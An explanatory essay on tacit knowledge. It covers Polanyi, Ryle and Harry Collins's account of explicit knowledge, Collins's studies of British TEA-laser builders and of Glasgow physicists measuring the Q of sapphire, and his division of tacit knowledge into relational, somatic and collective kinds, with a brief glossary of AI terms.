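# Tacit knowledge and whether understanding of complex systems can be made explicit

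## What is tacit knowledge, and what counts as making it explicit?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people have not passed on through documents alone, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through words, diagrams, code or other records to someone able to interpret them. The idea of tacit knowledge took shape in the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century. It has since spread to sociology, education, medicine and management, where people do not always use it to mean the same thing.

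Suppose a laboratory wants to copy a machine that already runs somewhere else. Its staff are good physicists, and they have the published papers, the circuit diagrams and the parts list. They build the machine and it does not work, though they find nothing wrong when they check it against the drawings. Then one of them spends a week with the people who built the original, comes home and changes a few things, and the machine runs. Something close to this happened in Britain in the 1970s, when scientists tried to copy a new design of laser. The philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that none of them managed it from written sources alone.

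The visitor may have brought home knowledge that the builders could have written down but didn't, or knowledge that nobody could have written down. Most of the argument about tacit knowledge is over how much there is of each kind, and it is hard to have that argument without first deciding what writing knowledge down is supposed to achieve.

### Polanyi and Ryle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the subject its slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how they do it. Thornton points out that the slogan is ambiguous. It could mean that people cannot tell everything they know at once, though they could tell any given part of it if asked, or that there is some of it they could never tell, however long they tried.

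Polanyi thought that even perception relies on tacit knowledge. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he describes moving a hand in front of his eyes. The image of the hand keeps changing in colour, shape and size, yet he sees one steady hand because he relies on many clues from the visual field, the eye muscles and the inner ear, without attending to them. He argued that scientists do something similar when they spot a real pattern in nature. From this he drew a much stronger claim than the slogan, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a written formula is useless to anyone who does not tacitly grasp how to read and apply it.

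The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued for a related idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing that something is the case (that Paris is in France) from knowing how to do something (how to swim, how to argue). A witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Ryle rejected the view that intelligent action always consists of consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well meant consulting a further rule first, nobody would ever get started. *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a chapter comparing the two thinkers, finds that both use the same kind of regress argument against the same overly intellectual picture of a knower.

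Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a special case of knowing that. It matters more here that Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that differs from Polanyi's distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Much knowing how is explicit. For example, someone who has never reset a router can do it by following the leaflet.

### Why start from "explicit"?

Harry Collins, the Cardiff University sociologist who studied the laser builders, expected to write a book on tacit knowledge in about four weeks, but it took two years. He later explained in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that he first had to understand explicit knowledge, and as far as he could see nobody had ever worked out what that was. The first half of the book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), is therefore about explicit knowledge. The second half divides tacit knowledge into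 three kinds, which Collins calls relational, somatic and collective.

Part of the trouble was that "tacit" has two meanings. In *Codes, Signs and the Explicit*, a working paper that covers some of the same ground as the book, Collins notes that the dictionary uses the word for what people have not expressed, while Polanyi used it for what they cannot express. Its opposite is "explicit" in the dictionary's sense and "explicable" in Polanyi's. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a workshop and still disagree about whether its knowledge is tacit, because one means that nobody has written it down and the other that nobody could. Charles Lowney, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, reports that Collins also distinguishes eight grades of "cannot", from inconvenient to impossible.

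Collins also wanted to explain explicit knowledge without starting from something that already has meaning. Symbols and signs already have meaning, so starting from them would risk circularity. He started instead from "strings", which are "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns", such as ink on paper, sound waves in air, electrical states in a chip, or the marks that waves leave on a beach. Almost any physical object counts as a string unless it is completely featureless or completely random. Collins later remarked that "thing" might have been a better word.

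A string by itself conveys no knowledge. According to the working paper, a French cookery book is a stack of inked paper that some readers of French can interpret as instructions for cooking coq au vin. The book itself cannot explain anything, though people say that it does. A machine does contain the secret of how it works, but reverse engineering, taking a device apart to find out how it works, succeeds only for people who were already close to being able to build the device themselves. Collins gives the example of an integrated circuit falling into the hands of a computer engineer before the invention of the semiconductor. The engineer could learn nothing usable from it.

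The working paper then distinguishes what Collins calls transformation from translation. In transformation, anyone with a look-up table can turn English letters into Morse, Morse into binary digits, and the digits back into English letters, as often as they like, and end with exactly the original letters. Translation depends on what two groups of people mean by their words, and no look-up table contains those meanings. Collins has a Chinese edition of one of his own books, and is sure that if someone translated it back into English without seeing the original, the result would differ quite a bit. Stored patterns can therefore be copied perfectly, but what readers make of them depends on the readers.

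If strings have no meaning, it is hard to explain why a cookbook is so much easier to read as a cookbook than as a poem about clouds. Collins says that a string "affords" some interpretations more than others, but admits that the word covers for something he cannot explain. Another reviewer, the science educator Keith Taber (2013), objects to the breadth of the scheme in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. On Collins's definitions, a shove in the back is a form of communication, and a stone that someone uses to prop open a door has "learned" to prop it. That does seem unhelpful to anyone who wants to know how pupils learn algebra. It is less of a problem for someone asking what an archive holds after everyone who could read it has died, which is roughly the situation the notion of a string fits best.

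### Four ways of making something explicit

For Collins, explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can transfer, at least to some extent, using strings when the circumstances are right. Lowney lists the four things Collins counts as making knowledge explicit.

The simplest way to make knowledge explicit is *elaboration*, which means supplying a longer string. A fitter reads "tighten firmly", asks how firmly, and gets a figure for the torque and a warning about the thread. *Transformation* replaces a string the reader cannot interpret with one the reader can, as when a cryptographer decodes a message into English. *Mechanization* means building a machine that does what a person used to do. One of Collins's examples is a device that scans clean print and types it out again, which could work as fast as any human typist.

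The last is *explanation*, in which someone turns causes and effects into a scientific account. Polanyi himself supplied a good example for the bicycle. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α has to steer into a curve on the side of the imbalance, and the radius r of that curve depends on the speed v:

r ∝ v²/α

Doubling the speed quadruples the radius of the curve the rider needs, and doubling the imbalance halves it. Nobody rides by this formula, because no human could work it out and act on it in time, although a robot with faster reactions might. So the formula makes part of cycling explicit in the sense of explanation, and a robot that used it would make that part explicit in the sense of mechanization too, but neither would help a child learn to ride.

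Collins says he put this list together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel", and would be happier with a theory that made it obvious why there are four items and not three or five. Lowney had observed that building a machine is just one more exchange of patterns between materials. On that reading, it is unclear why a machine should make anything explicit to anybody. Collins answers that nobody would build a machine unless they could use or interpret it, so it makes something explicit to them, as a page does to its reader.

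Thornton's deeper objection is that Collins describes tasks and processes in the world rather than anybody's knowledge of them. Suppose a skilled typist finds the keys without thinking about where they are, and an engineer somewhere else builds a typing machine. On Collins's account, the typist's knowledge has become less tacit, even though nothing about the typist has changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". The notion of a string adds to the problem. If nearly every object is a string, and ordinary cause and effect counts as the transformation of strings, it is hard to see what remains tacit.

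Collins wants to treat knowledge as a kind of stuff that people pass around. He also holds that only humans know anything, and he admits that he has not yet reconciled the two views.

Thornton seems to be right about the typist, because whether a person has tacit knowledge ought to depend on that person. But Collins's focus on the task is more useful for deciding whether a practice can continue without its current practitioners. A firm with a typing machine can get its letters typed after the typists retire, but that doesn't mean the firm, or anyone in it, now knows what the typists knew.

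### Record, ability and understanding

Having a record of a system, being able to produce it, and understanding it are different things that are often confused. Here, understanding a system means being able to say why it behaves as it does, predict what a change would do to it, and repair it when it fails, not just being able to run it.

People can often do something without being able to explain how. Taber can walk but could not describe the sequence of muscle contractions involved. Some of the laser builders fitted a short electrical lead because the design they were copying had one, without knowing that its length mattered. Their lasers worked, but it is doubtful whether anybody knew anything about the lead. People can also have an example or an explanation without the ability. The engineer with the chip from the future has a perfect specimen but cannot make another, and a physicist may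 understand Polanyi's formula completely and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

A record can be good enough for copying something but useless for producing a variation of it. Collins imagines a machine that scans the Mona Lisa, stores the position of every atom on its surface, and drives a second machine that paints a copy nobody can tell from the original by eye. The owner of the machines is no closer to knowing how to paint a smile on a different face, because the record captures only this one smile. People usually find out whether their record is good for more than copying when they want a variation or when something breaks.

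Asking an expert does not always produce an accurate record of what she knows, either. Taber takes up Guy Claxton's warning about research on children's ideas of science. A researcher asks a pupil why water evaporates, the pupil makes up an answer that feels right, and the researcher records it as the pupil's theory, although the pupil had only a feel for how things go before the question. Presumably the same can happen with engineers. A veteran who is asked how she tunes a machine may sincerely improvise an answer that has little connection to what she does.

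In practice, researchers who study tacit knowledge rely on a crude test of whether a competent outsider can succeed with the documents alone, without meeting anyone who has already done the task. The laser builders failed this test. The test is valuable because its result depends on whether the machine runs, not on what anyone believes about their own knowledge.

A single success on this test shows that the documents were sufficient for that reader, but a competent reader also relies on years of training that the documents don't contain. A historian given the same documents would fail. A failure shows that something was missing, but not whether anyone could have written it down. As Collins says, to the person who lacks it, knowledge that nobody thought to mention looks and feels just like knowledge that nobody could put into words. The test also measures ability rather than understanding,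 so an outsider could pass it by faithfully copying every detail, including the short leads, while understanding very little.

### Some terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, developers run the model on large amounts of data while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reading and writing files. The training stack is everything that goes into training a model: the data, code, hardware, tests and procedures, as well as the practice of the staff. Weights are a string in Collins's sense and are easy to copy without loss. Someone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model but may still be unable to train another like it or explain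 why it behaves as it does.

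## What did the studies of laser building and sapphire measurement show?

In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists trying to build a new kind of gas laser. His study became the best-known test of whether competent outsiders can succeed with documents alone. Nearly thirty years later he watched physicists in Glasgow trying to reproduce a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. In both cases capable scientists failed, then succeeded after spending time with people who already knew how. These results seem to be strong evidence for tacit knowledge, though how strong depends on the details.

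### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. A gas laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this with pulses too short for an arc to form. It also sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. This design, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, first worked in early 1968 but was kept secret until early 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, puts the cost of the equipment at between £500 and £2,000, and says that anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

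In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He found them by asking at each laboratory for the names of others. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the research funding body, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The sample is small, but it probably includes every British laboratory that was building a TEA laser at the time.

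Builders succeeded if their laser worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, so anyone could see that the laser worked. He appreciated this more when he moved on to gravitational-wave detectors, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

Collins found that written sources had not been enough, including preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Every laboratory except the Canadian one had learned through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. Of the twelve transfers of information he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. One contact was often not enough, and people who visited, went home and built a laser that did not work then visited or telephoned again. It also mattered whom they visited,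 as both attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser failed.

### Leads, banister rail and four theories

A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be. The TEA laser had a big, heavy capacitor, which a builder would naturally put on the bench. Collins told Physics Today that the lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current, and this laser depended on a very sudden pulse. People who had visited a working laser copied the elaborate metal frame they had seen holding the capacitor close to the electrode, though some had no idea why it mattered. Yet anyone who knows the reason can write it down in one sentence.

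The electrodes of a later version caused the opposite problem, because builders had exact information about the shape but nobody had told them how little exactness mattered. The laboratory behind the design supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossibly hard to make. Another British laboratory shaped them roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins reckons that communication between the laboratories might have saved about six months and £2,000.

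Knowing what to ignore seems to have been a large part of the skill. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, describes a case from Collins's later book *Changing Order*. The physicist Bob Harrison had one working laser and was building a second. Collins noticed that the wires in the two machines differed in thickness, and a graduate student agreed that this might stop the discharge from forming properly. Harrison ignored the difference, and he was right. The list of things that don't matter is endless, so no set of instructions can include them all, and Thornton concludes that written guidance always depends on some unwritten judgement. This may well be true, but it is also true of the recipes people follow successfully every day, so it can't by itself explain why people failed with the instructions for this laser.

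Often the experts did not know what they were doing right. One scientist told Collins that his group had replaced a row of pins with fins, then added trigger wires to disturb an electric field they thought was too even. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had in mind. He said he had four contradictory theories of how these lasers worked. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did nothing and they gave up.

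The experts also deliberately withheld some of what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article should be enough to show that you've built the laser, but never enough to let anyone else build it. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some hosts answered every question and volunteered nothing, which works because visitors rarely know what to ask. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". University groups feared rivals with more money. The British defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon was too far ahead to worry about the universities, and most of the other laboratories got help there.

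### The Q of sapphire

A struck bell rings for a while, whereas a struck brick hardly rings at all. Physicists measure the difference with the quality factor, or Q. If an object vibrates f times a second, and the size of the vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time τ, then

Q = πfτ

A team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had been reporting Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature for about twenty years. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by this formula τ was about 53 minutes. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, which at the same frequency would be less than seven minutes. (Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gives ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he read Q as a number of seconds. That can't be right, and it contradicts his own report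 that a good measurement took about 20 minutes.) People building gravitational-wave detectors cared about this because they wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q, so that the mirrors' own vibrations would add less noise to the signal.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, switches the field off, and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. Very few mistakes make it look higher, so a high reading is good evidence that the experimenter has mastered the technique, much as a wall smoking under the beam is for a laser builder.

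Physicists in the West had some reasons to believe the Russian results. The results broke no known law, and Kip Thorne, a well-known theorist at Caltech, had in effect vouched for Braginsky for two decades. But few Western physicists knew the Moscow group personally, and one said the experiments involved a great deal of black magic. People also wondered whether the Russians had special crystals grown for military purposes, and the Russians did not correct this impression.

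In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody obtained a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that a history like this would almost be enough to discredit a claim about the paranormal, but the Glasgow group kept going. In June 1999 Checkhov returned with another crystal, and after a week of very long days they measured a Q of over 100 million, the first in the West. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, and a member of the group later repeated the measurement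 at Stanford with no Russian present.

### What the visits passed on

Some of what the Glasgow group learned was mundane. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long and accepted a worse vacuum, since most runs were only trials. He also kept his suspensions as short as possible, while the group had used long ones like those planned for the real detectors. Shortening the thread made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk thread instead of the group's steel piano wire.

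The thread also needed grease. The Russians' book mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but didn't specify how much to use. One of Checkhov's methods was to run the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried this and found that only some people had the right skin for it, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on each thread. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. An experimenter whom Collins watched could tell by eye that one run had slightly too little grease, but could only say there was a feel for it.

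The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Trust mattered because people don't persist for months with a measurement they suspect is impossible. Collins presents this trust as something that came from working side by side and that nobody could describe exactly. But part of it sounds like ordinary evidence. When Checkhov predicted that a change would make the reading worse, the group tried it and the reading did get worse.

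Collins suggests that experimenters could put some of this into their papers by reporting how hard the work was, so that readers trying to repeat it would not give up too soon. In his invented example, a group needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success and now needs about seven runs for each new sample.

The article also lists five reasons why knowledge may pass between scientists in person but not on paper. Collins later replaced this list with a division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

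| Kind of knowledge | Why it stays unspoken | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps the tricks of the trade back, or the journal has no room for them | The poorer vacuum for trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't know what the learner needs to be told, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | The very short suspension |
| Ostensive | Pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys it, but words and pictures do not | How much care the clamp needs |
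| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without realizing it, and the learner picks up the habit | Parts of the handling of thread and grease |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language grammatically | None |

Collins puts several examples in more than one category. The vacuum and the suspension could each belong to either of the first two, and the grease to any of the middle three. He found no examples of the last category because both groups already shared the general language of physics. Philosophers care most about that category, so the sapphire study has little bearing on their dispute.

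### Does a failed copy show that knowledge is tacit?

Collins acknowledges that someone who cannot repeat an experiment may be clumsy or may lack the right equipment or materials. The original scientists may also have been secretive or written a poor report. The laser fails in the same way whichever of these is the cause.

Whether secrecy counts as a rival explanation depends on how tacit knowledge is defined. In the sapphire article, tacit knowledge includes anything that scientists can pass on in person but have not set out in words or diagrams, which covers trade secrets. The laser builders' secrecy is therefore no objection to Collins, who simply finds concealed knowledge philosophically dull. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks such cases deserve more attention because they show how unclear the relationship between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Anyone who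 uses the lasers as evidence that some knowledge is hard or impossible to write down needs to exclude the secrets first. This is difficult because a host who volunteers nothing looks just like one who has nothing to add, and Collins got people to admit to withholding information only after detailed technical probing. Secrecy can't explain everything, though, since visitors missed crucial details even in laboratories that hid nothing, and their hosts hadn't noticed those details either.

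Poor reports are a more serious problem for the laser study. In 2021 Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. But in 1974 he had written that at least the early articles did little more than claim priority, and that some of the people he interviewed thought them more misleading than helpful. The earlier account is probably more reliable because he wrote it when the interviews were fresh. If so, most of the failures show that people could not build the laser from articles that left things out on purpose, which is not very surprising.

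A fairer trial was just beginning when Collins published. In a footnote he describes a newer article with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory had decided to build a laser from it, and its staff began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the machining out. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end. The authors could have printed whatever they said on the telephone, and the same is true of everything the laboratories in the main study learned that way. The calls are therefore good evidence of mismatched salience, but not of knowledge that people cannot put into words.

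Psychologists who repeat each other's experiments have had similar trouble more recently. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 replication studies in the Netherlands. Many of the researchers had expected to follow the published procedure, and then had to ask the original authors what they had done. One thought the original paper was pretty good but could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the authors. Most of the missing details could presumably be explained in an email, but others could not, or not as easily. For example, an assistant whose job was to put participants under stress had to learn to be strict and cold, which she did by copying her supervisor and practising.

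Equipment and materials matter most in the sapphire case. The Glasgow group failed for three weeks with a crystal that was not good enough, then succeeded with a different crystal and another week of Checkhov's help, so those two episodes alone cannot separate the effect of skill from that of material. Later measurements found a high Q in American-grown sapphire, which rules out the idea that only Russian crystals were special, and the success at Stanford suggests that the person who went there brought the ability with them.

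Personal contact was not strictly necessary in either case. Collins notes that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, although the simpler version had apparently not occurred to them. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian sapphire measurements, using tungsten wire. People with enough background can sometimes rediscover what the documents leave out, though it usually takes them longer. The twenty-year gap in the sapphire case also partly reflects how long it took for anyone else to care about the result, or to believe it enough to persist.

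Collins told Marcelo Fetz, who interviewed him for *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), that the laser study had given a very clean result. Nobody succeeded without contact, but plenty of people failed with it, so the result was clean in only one direction. The laboratories that arranged visits may also have been keener or better connected than those that didn't, and there were too few laboratories to separate these effects. Collins also says in the interview that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the paper. He added the term after a referee suggested it. The paper offers the lasers as an illustration from a field he thought unusually suitable. Trevor Pinch, who wrote *The Golem* with him, was later among those who questioned how much such cases support. His *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (2013) examines some of the examples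 and the conclusions Collins draws from them.

The two studies show convincingly that scientists at the edge of a field routinely fail to write down what others need, often because they don't know it themselves. Most of the details Collins identified could go into a manual: the short lead, the banister rail, the poorer vacuum, and the short thread. The best candidates for knowledge that can't be put into words are the amount of grease, the care needed with the clamp, and the degree of polish on a tungsten wire. But Collins shows only that the experimenters had no vocabulary for these. He doesn't report that anyone tried to measure the thickness of the grease film and publish the figure.

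## What are the three kinds of tacit knowledge?

When Collins wrote about the sapphire work, he had no clear way to tell whether the right amount of grease was a figure that nobody had measured or a feel in the fingers that no figure could replace. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorts tacit knowledge by which of three things stops people from making it explicit: the way people happen to deal with one another, the way human bodies and brains work, or the way societies work.

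| Kind | Why it stays unspoken | How people learn it | Could anyone make it explicit, according to Collins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational ("weak") | Secrecy, cost, or nobody sees that it matters | Asking, watching, working alongside someone | Any one item, yes; the whole stock, never |
| Somatic ("medium") | People can't act on the rules, even if they have them | Practice, usually with demonstration | Yes in principle, through science and often through machines |
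| Collective ("strong") | The right thing to do changes with the society | Living and talking among the people who have it | Not as far as anyone can foresee |

The labels "weak" and "strong" refer to how hard it is to make the knowledge explicit, not how hard it is to learn. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary for business readers, notes that the order is roughly reversed for learners. Children absorb the customs around them from birth without noticing, but may need years and a willing master to learn a trade.

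### Relational tacit knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but nobody does. Collins added this kind last and came to think that his earlier work had mixed it up with the other two. Four of its five varieties come from the sapphire article: concealed knowledge, ostensive knowledge (which people convey by pointing or showing), mismatched salience and unrecognized knowledge. The fifth is logistically demanding knowledge, which people could write down, but only with more effort than seems worthwhile.

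Collins's example of the fifth is an old warehouseman who knows where everything is. The man could not list what is on the shelves, but if someone shows him a broken part, he walks straight to the replacement. Collins counts the man's own ability as somatic. For the firm, the knowledge is relational, because it could have paid for numbered racks and a catalogue but chose not to, as it may reasonably do while the man is reliable.

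Concealment also happens outside rivalries between laboratories. Collins quotes an account of Japanese pottery workshops where apprentices are expected to steal the master's secrets by looking. If an apprentice asks a question, the master asks why he hasn't been watching. Unrecognized knowledge can become an ordinary specification once somebody works out what matters. One laser builder knew that his electrical leads had to be "short", but the leads he considered short were still too long. Once people understood the electronics, they specified a length of eight inches or less.

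A person could therefore write down any one of these items. Collins argues that people will never write down all of them, and he gives a separate reason for every variety except ostensive knowledge. Ending concealment would require everyone to stop keeping secrets, which he thinks is about as likely as the end of crime. Cataloguing everything will always cost too much. Eliminating mismatched salience would require people to know what is in each other's heads, and only very small groups, such as married couples or military platoons, come close to that. Recognizing everything unrecognized would mean finishing science. People also keep changing how they work, so a laboratory that wrote up every trick it used last year would have some new ones this year.

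Taber thinks this category doesn't belong with the other two. If an engineer knows a trick and keeps quiet about it, she has explicit knowledge and everybody else is ignorant of it, so the trick isn't tacit for anyone. This objection is fair for secrets, but it works less well for unrecognized knowledge, such as a lead that a builder gets right by habit, because at the time neither he nor his visitor could have said what mattered. Collins admits that the category is a mixed one. He keeps it together because people acquire everything in it by spending time with someone who already has it, just as they acquire the other two kinds.

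It is hard to say what evidence would disprove Collins's claim about single items of knowledge. If an expert had noticed a detail, wanted to share it, had plenty of time and still couldn't state it, Collins could reply that the knowledge had been somatic or collective. His claim about the whole stock of knowledge is easier to test. It would be false if a working group of any size documented its practice so completely that newcomers never had to ask questions, and kept the documentation complete as the work changed.

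### Somatic tacit knowledge

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot perform by following rules, because of how their bodies and brains work. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi's formula for balancing is correct, but no rider could apply it in time.

Collins asks what would happen if the fall were slower. He called a 2007 article "Bicycling on the Moon", and in the book he moved the ride to a small asteroid with almost no gravity. There a rider could notice that she was leaning to the left, look up the correct steering angle in a booklet, turn the handlebars and wait, much as people put together flat-pack furniture. The asteroid is the better choice. The time t that a rider takes to topple depends on the strength of gravity g:

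t ∝ 1/√g

The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so a fall would take only about two and a half times as long, and a person balancing there would still need the knack. On a rocky asteroid a kilometre across, a fall that lasts one second on Earth would last about three minutes. The rules of balancing would be the same, but a human would have time to follow them. Collins concludes that balancing is tacit on Earth because human reactions are too slow, not because of the nature of the knowledge.

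He treats chess in the same way. IBM's program Deep Blue beat grandmasters partly by calculating a few more moves ahead than they could. A human player with a hundred years for each move and a long enough life could do the same calculations, and presumably would, since she would win more games.

People learn such skills through practice. Collins compares the change in a cyclist's nerves and muscles to the growth of a weightlifter's muscles, which nobody can bring about by reading. Tips such as looking well ahead rather than at the ground can help a learner, but instructions about balance itself don't. People may also lack conscious access to what their bodies have learned. When Collins, a fairly accurate touch typist, tried to write out the keyboard layout without looking, he had no idea where the letters were.

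In all these cases, a description exists, or could exist, that a fast enough machine could use but people can't. Collins calls this somatic-limit tacit knowledge. He also allows for the opposite case, somatic-affordance tacit knowledge, where people can do something machines can't because only flesh and nerves have the right physical properties.

He explains this case with a sieve, which sorts stones into two heaps. Measuring each stone's smallest diameter and comparing it with the holes would give the same heaps only if the stones were round and someone shook the sieve for long enough. Long, thin stones would mostly stay on top, even though they are narrow enough to fall through. To predict what the sieve will do, an engineer would need to know the shapes of all the stones, their friction, and how long and how hard someone shook it. Nothing about the sieve is mysterious, but using it is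 much easier than reproducing its effect by other means. The same may be true of tendons, or of the way a grandmaster sees a threatening position.

Collins thinks somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle. Scientists could describe it as a sequence of causes and effects, and engineers could often build a machine to do the same job, within the limits of their materials. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes Collins as saying that "mechanism" would be a better word than "tacit knowledge" for most such processes.

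A bodily skill that nobody could explain as cause and effect, even with a full understanding of the nerves and muscles involved, would count against his claim. He shows that nobody has given a good reason to believe such a skill exists, but he does not prove that none does. Because his claim is about what science could do in principle, no number of failed explanations would refute it.

### Salutes and greetings

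Collins sees a much bigger gap between somatic and collective knowledge than between relational and somatic knowledge. He bases this on a distinction between two types of action that he developed earlier with the philosopher Martin Kusch. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a salute and a greeting.

A salute is a *mimeomorphic* action, which means that anyone who repeats the same movements has performed the same act. A greeting is *polimorphic*, which means that the movements have to change with the social setting. Someone who greets his boss, his grandmother and a stranger on a night bus in the same way will soon seem joking, hostile or mad. To reproduce a polimorphic action, a person therefore has to understand the situation.

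Many jobs contain both kinds of action. A factory can record the movements of a skilled worker spraying a chair with paint, and have a machine repeat them on the next chair. But the worker would spray differently if the paint were running low or contained a precious metal, or if the customer wanted a cheap job by lunchtime. How the spraying changes depends on what people want from the chair. Even a salute is mimeomorphic only in its execution, since knowing whom to salute, and when, is a social matter. Collins holds that polimorphic actions are the only ones that people cannot now make explicit in any of his four ways.

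### Collective tacit knowledge

Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a social group holds and that individuals acquire by taking part in the group's life. Gyroscopes can keep a bicycle upright, but crossing a busy junction also requires this social knowledge. The cyclist has to catch a driver's eye in a way that secures safe passage without inviting some other response, and how to do this differs between Amsterdam and Delhi.

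Collins's most vivid example comes from a visit to China in 2005. To save a few hundred metres, his driver left an elevated highway by crossing to the wrong side and going down the ramp that other cars were coming up. The oncoming cars passed on either side, and the Chinese passengers did not think it worth remarking on. Collins suggests that drivers there shared the responsibility for avoiding accidents, as he thought Italian drivers also did, whereas British and American drivers expect one another to keep to the rules and become furious when somebody doesn't. But he adds that knowing this would not teach anyone to drive in either place. Chinese habits wouldn't work in Italy, even though the two countries share the principle. These are one traveller's impressions, and he says that things may have changed since, although such a change would help his argument somewhat.

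He uses the same contrast to criticize a well-known account of skill by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. In their account, a learner driver passes through five stages, from following rules such as changing gear at 20 miles an hour to responding to whole situations without thinking. The account treats handling traffic as the same kind of skill as controlling the car, but a driver who moves abroad has to learn the traffic again despite still knowing how to change gear.

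Language has the same character. Collins borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions by matching their shapes against a table of prepared answers. Searle wanted to show that giving the right answers does not require understanding. Collins wants to know whether the room could do for conversation what the asteroid does for cycling, by letting someone follow rules where people normally rely on a knack. He imagines an English version with questions and answers of 100 characters each. A keyboard offers about 100 characters, so the number of possible strings of 200 characters is

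100²⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

which is vastly more than the number of particles in the universe. But suppose that somebody sorts through them anyway and keeps every sensible exchange. The table would still preserve only one moment of the language. A room from the 1940s would sound archaic now, and a room that went on chatting about brands of mayonnaise just after a nuclear war would look idiotic. An attendant could keep revising the table, but then the attendant would be the one who knew how people talk.

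People pick up collective knowledge through immersion, by joining in the talk and activities of those who have it, and it fades with long isolation. A fluent speaker who spends a day alone is still fluent that evening, but after enough years alone would be out of date. Collins argues that talk alone can be enough to acquire this knowledge. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, he passed as one of them in a test of his answers, though he had made no significant contribution to their experiments.

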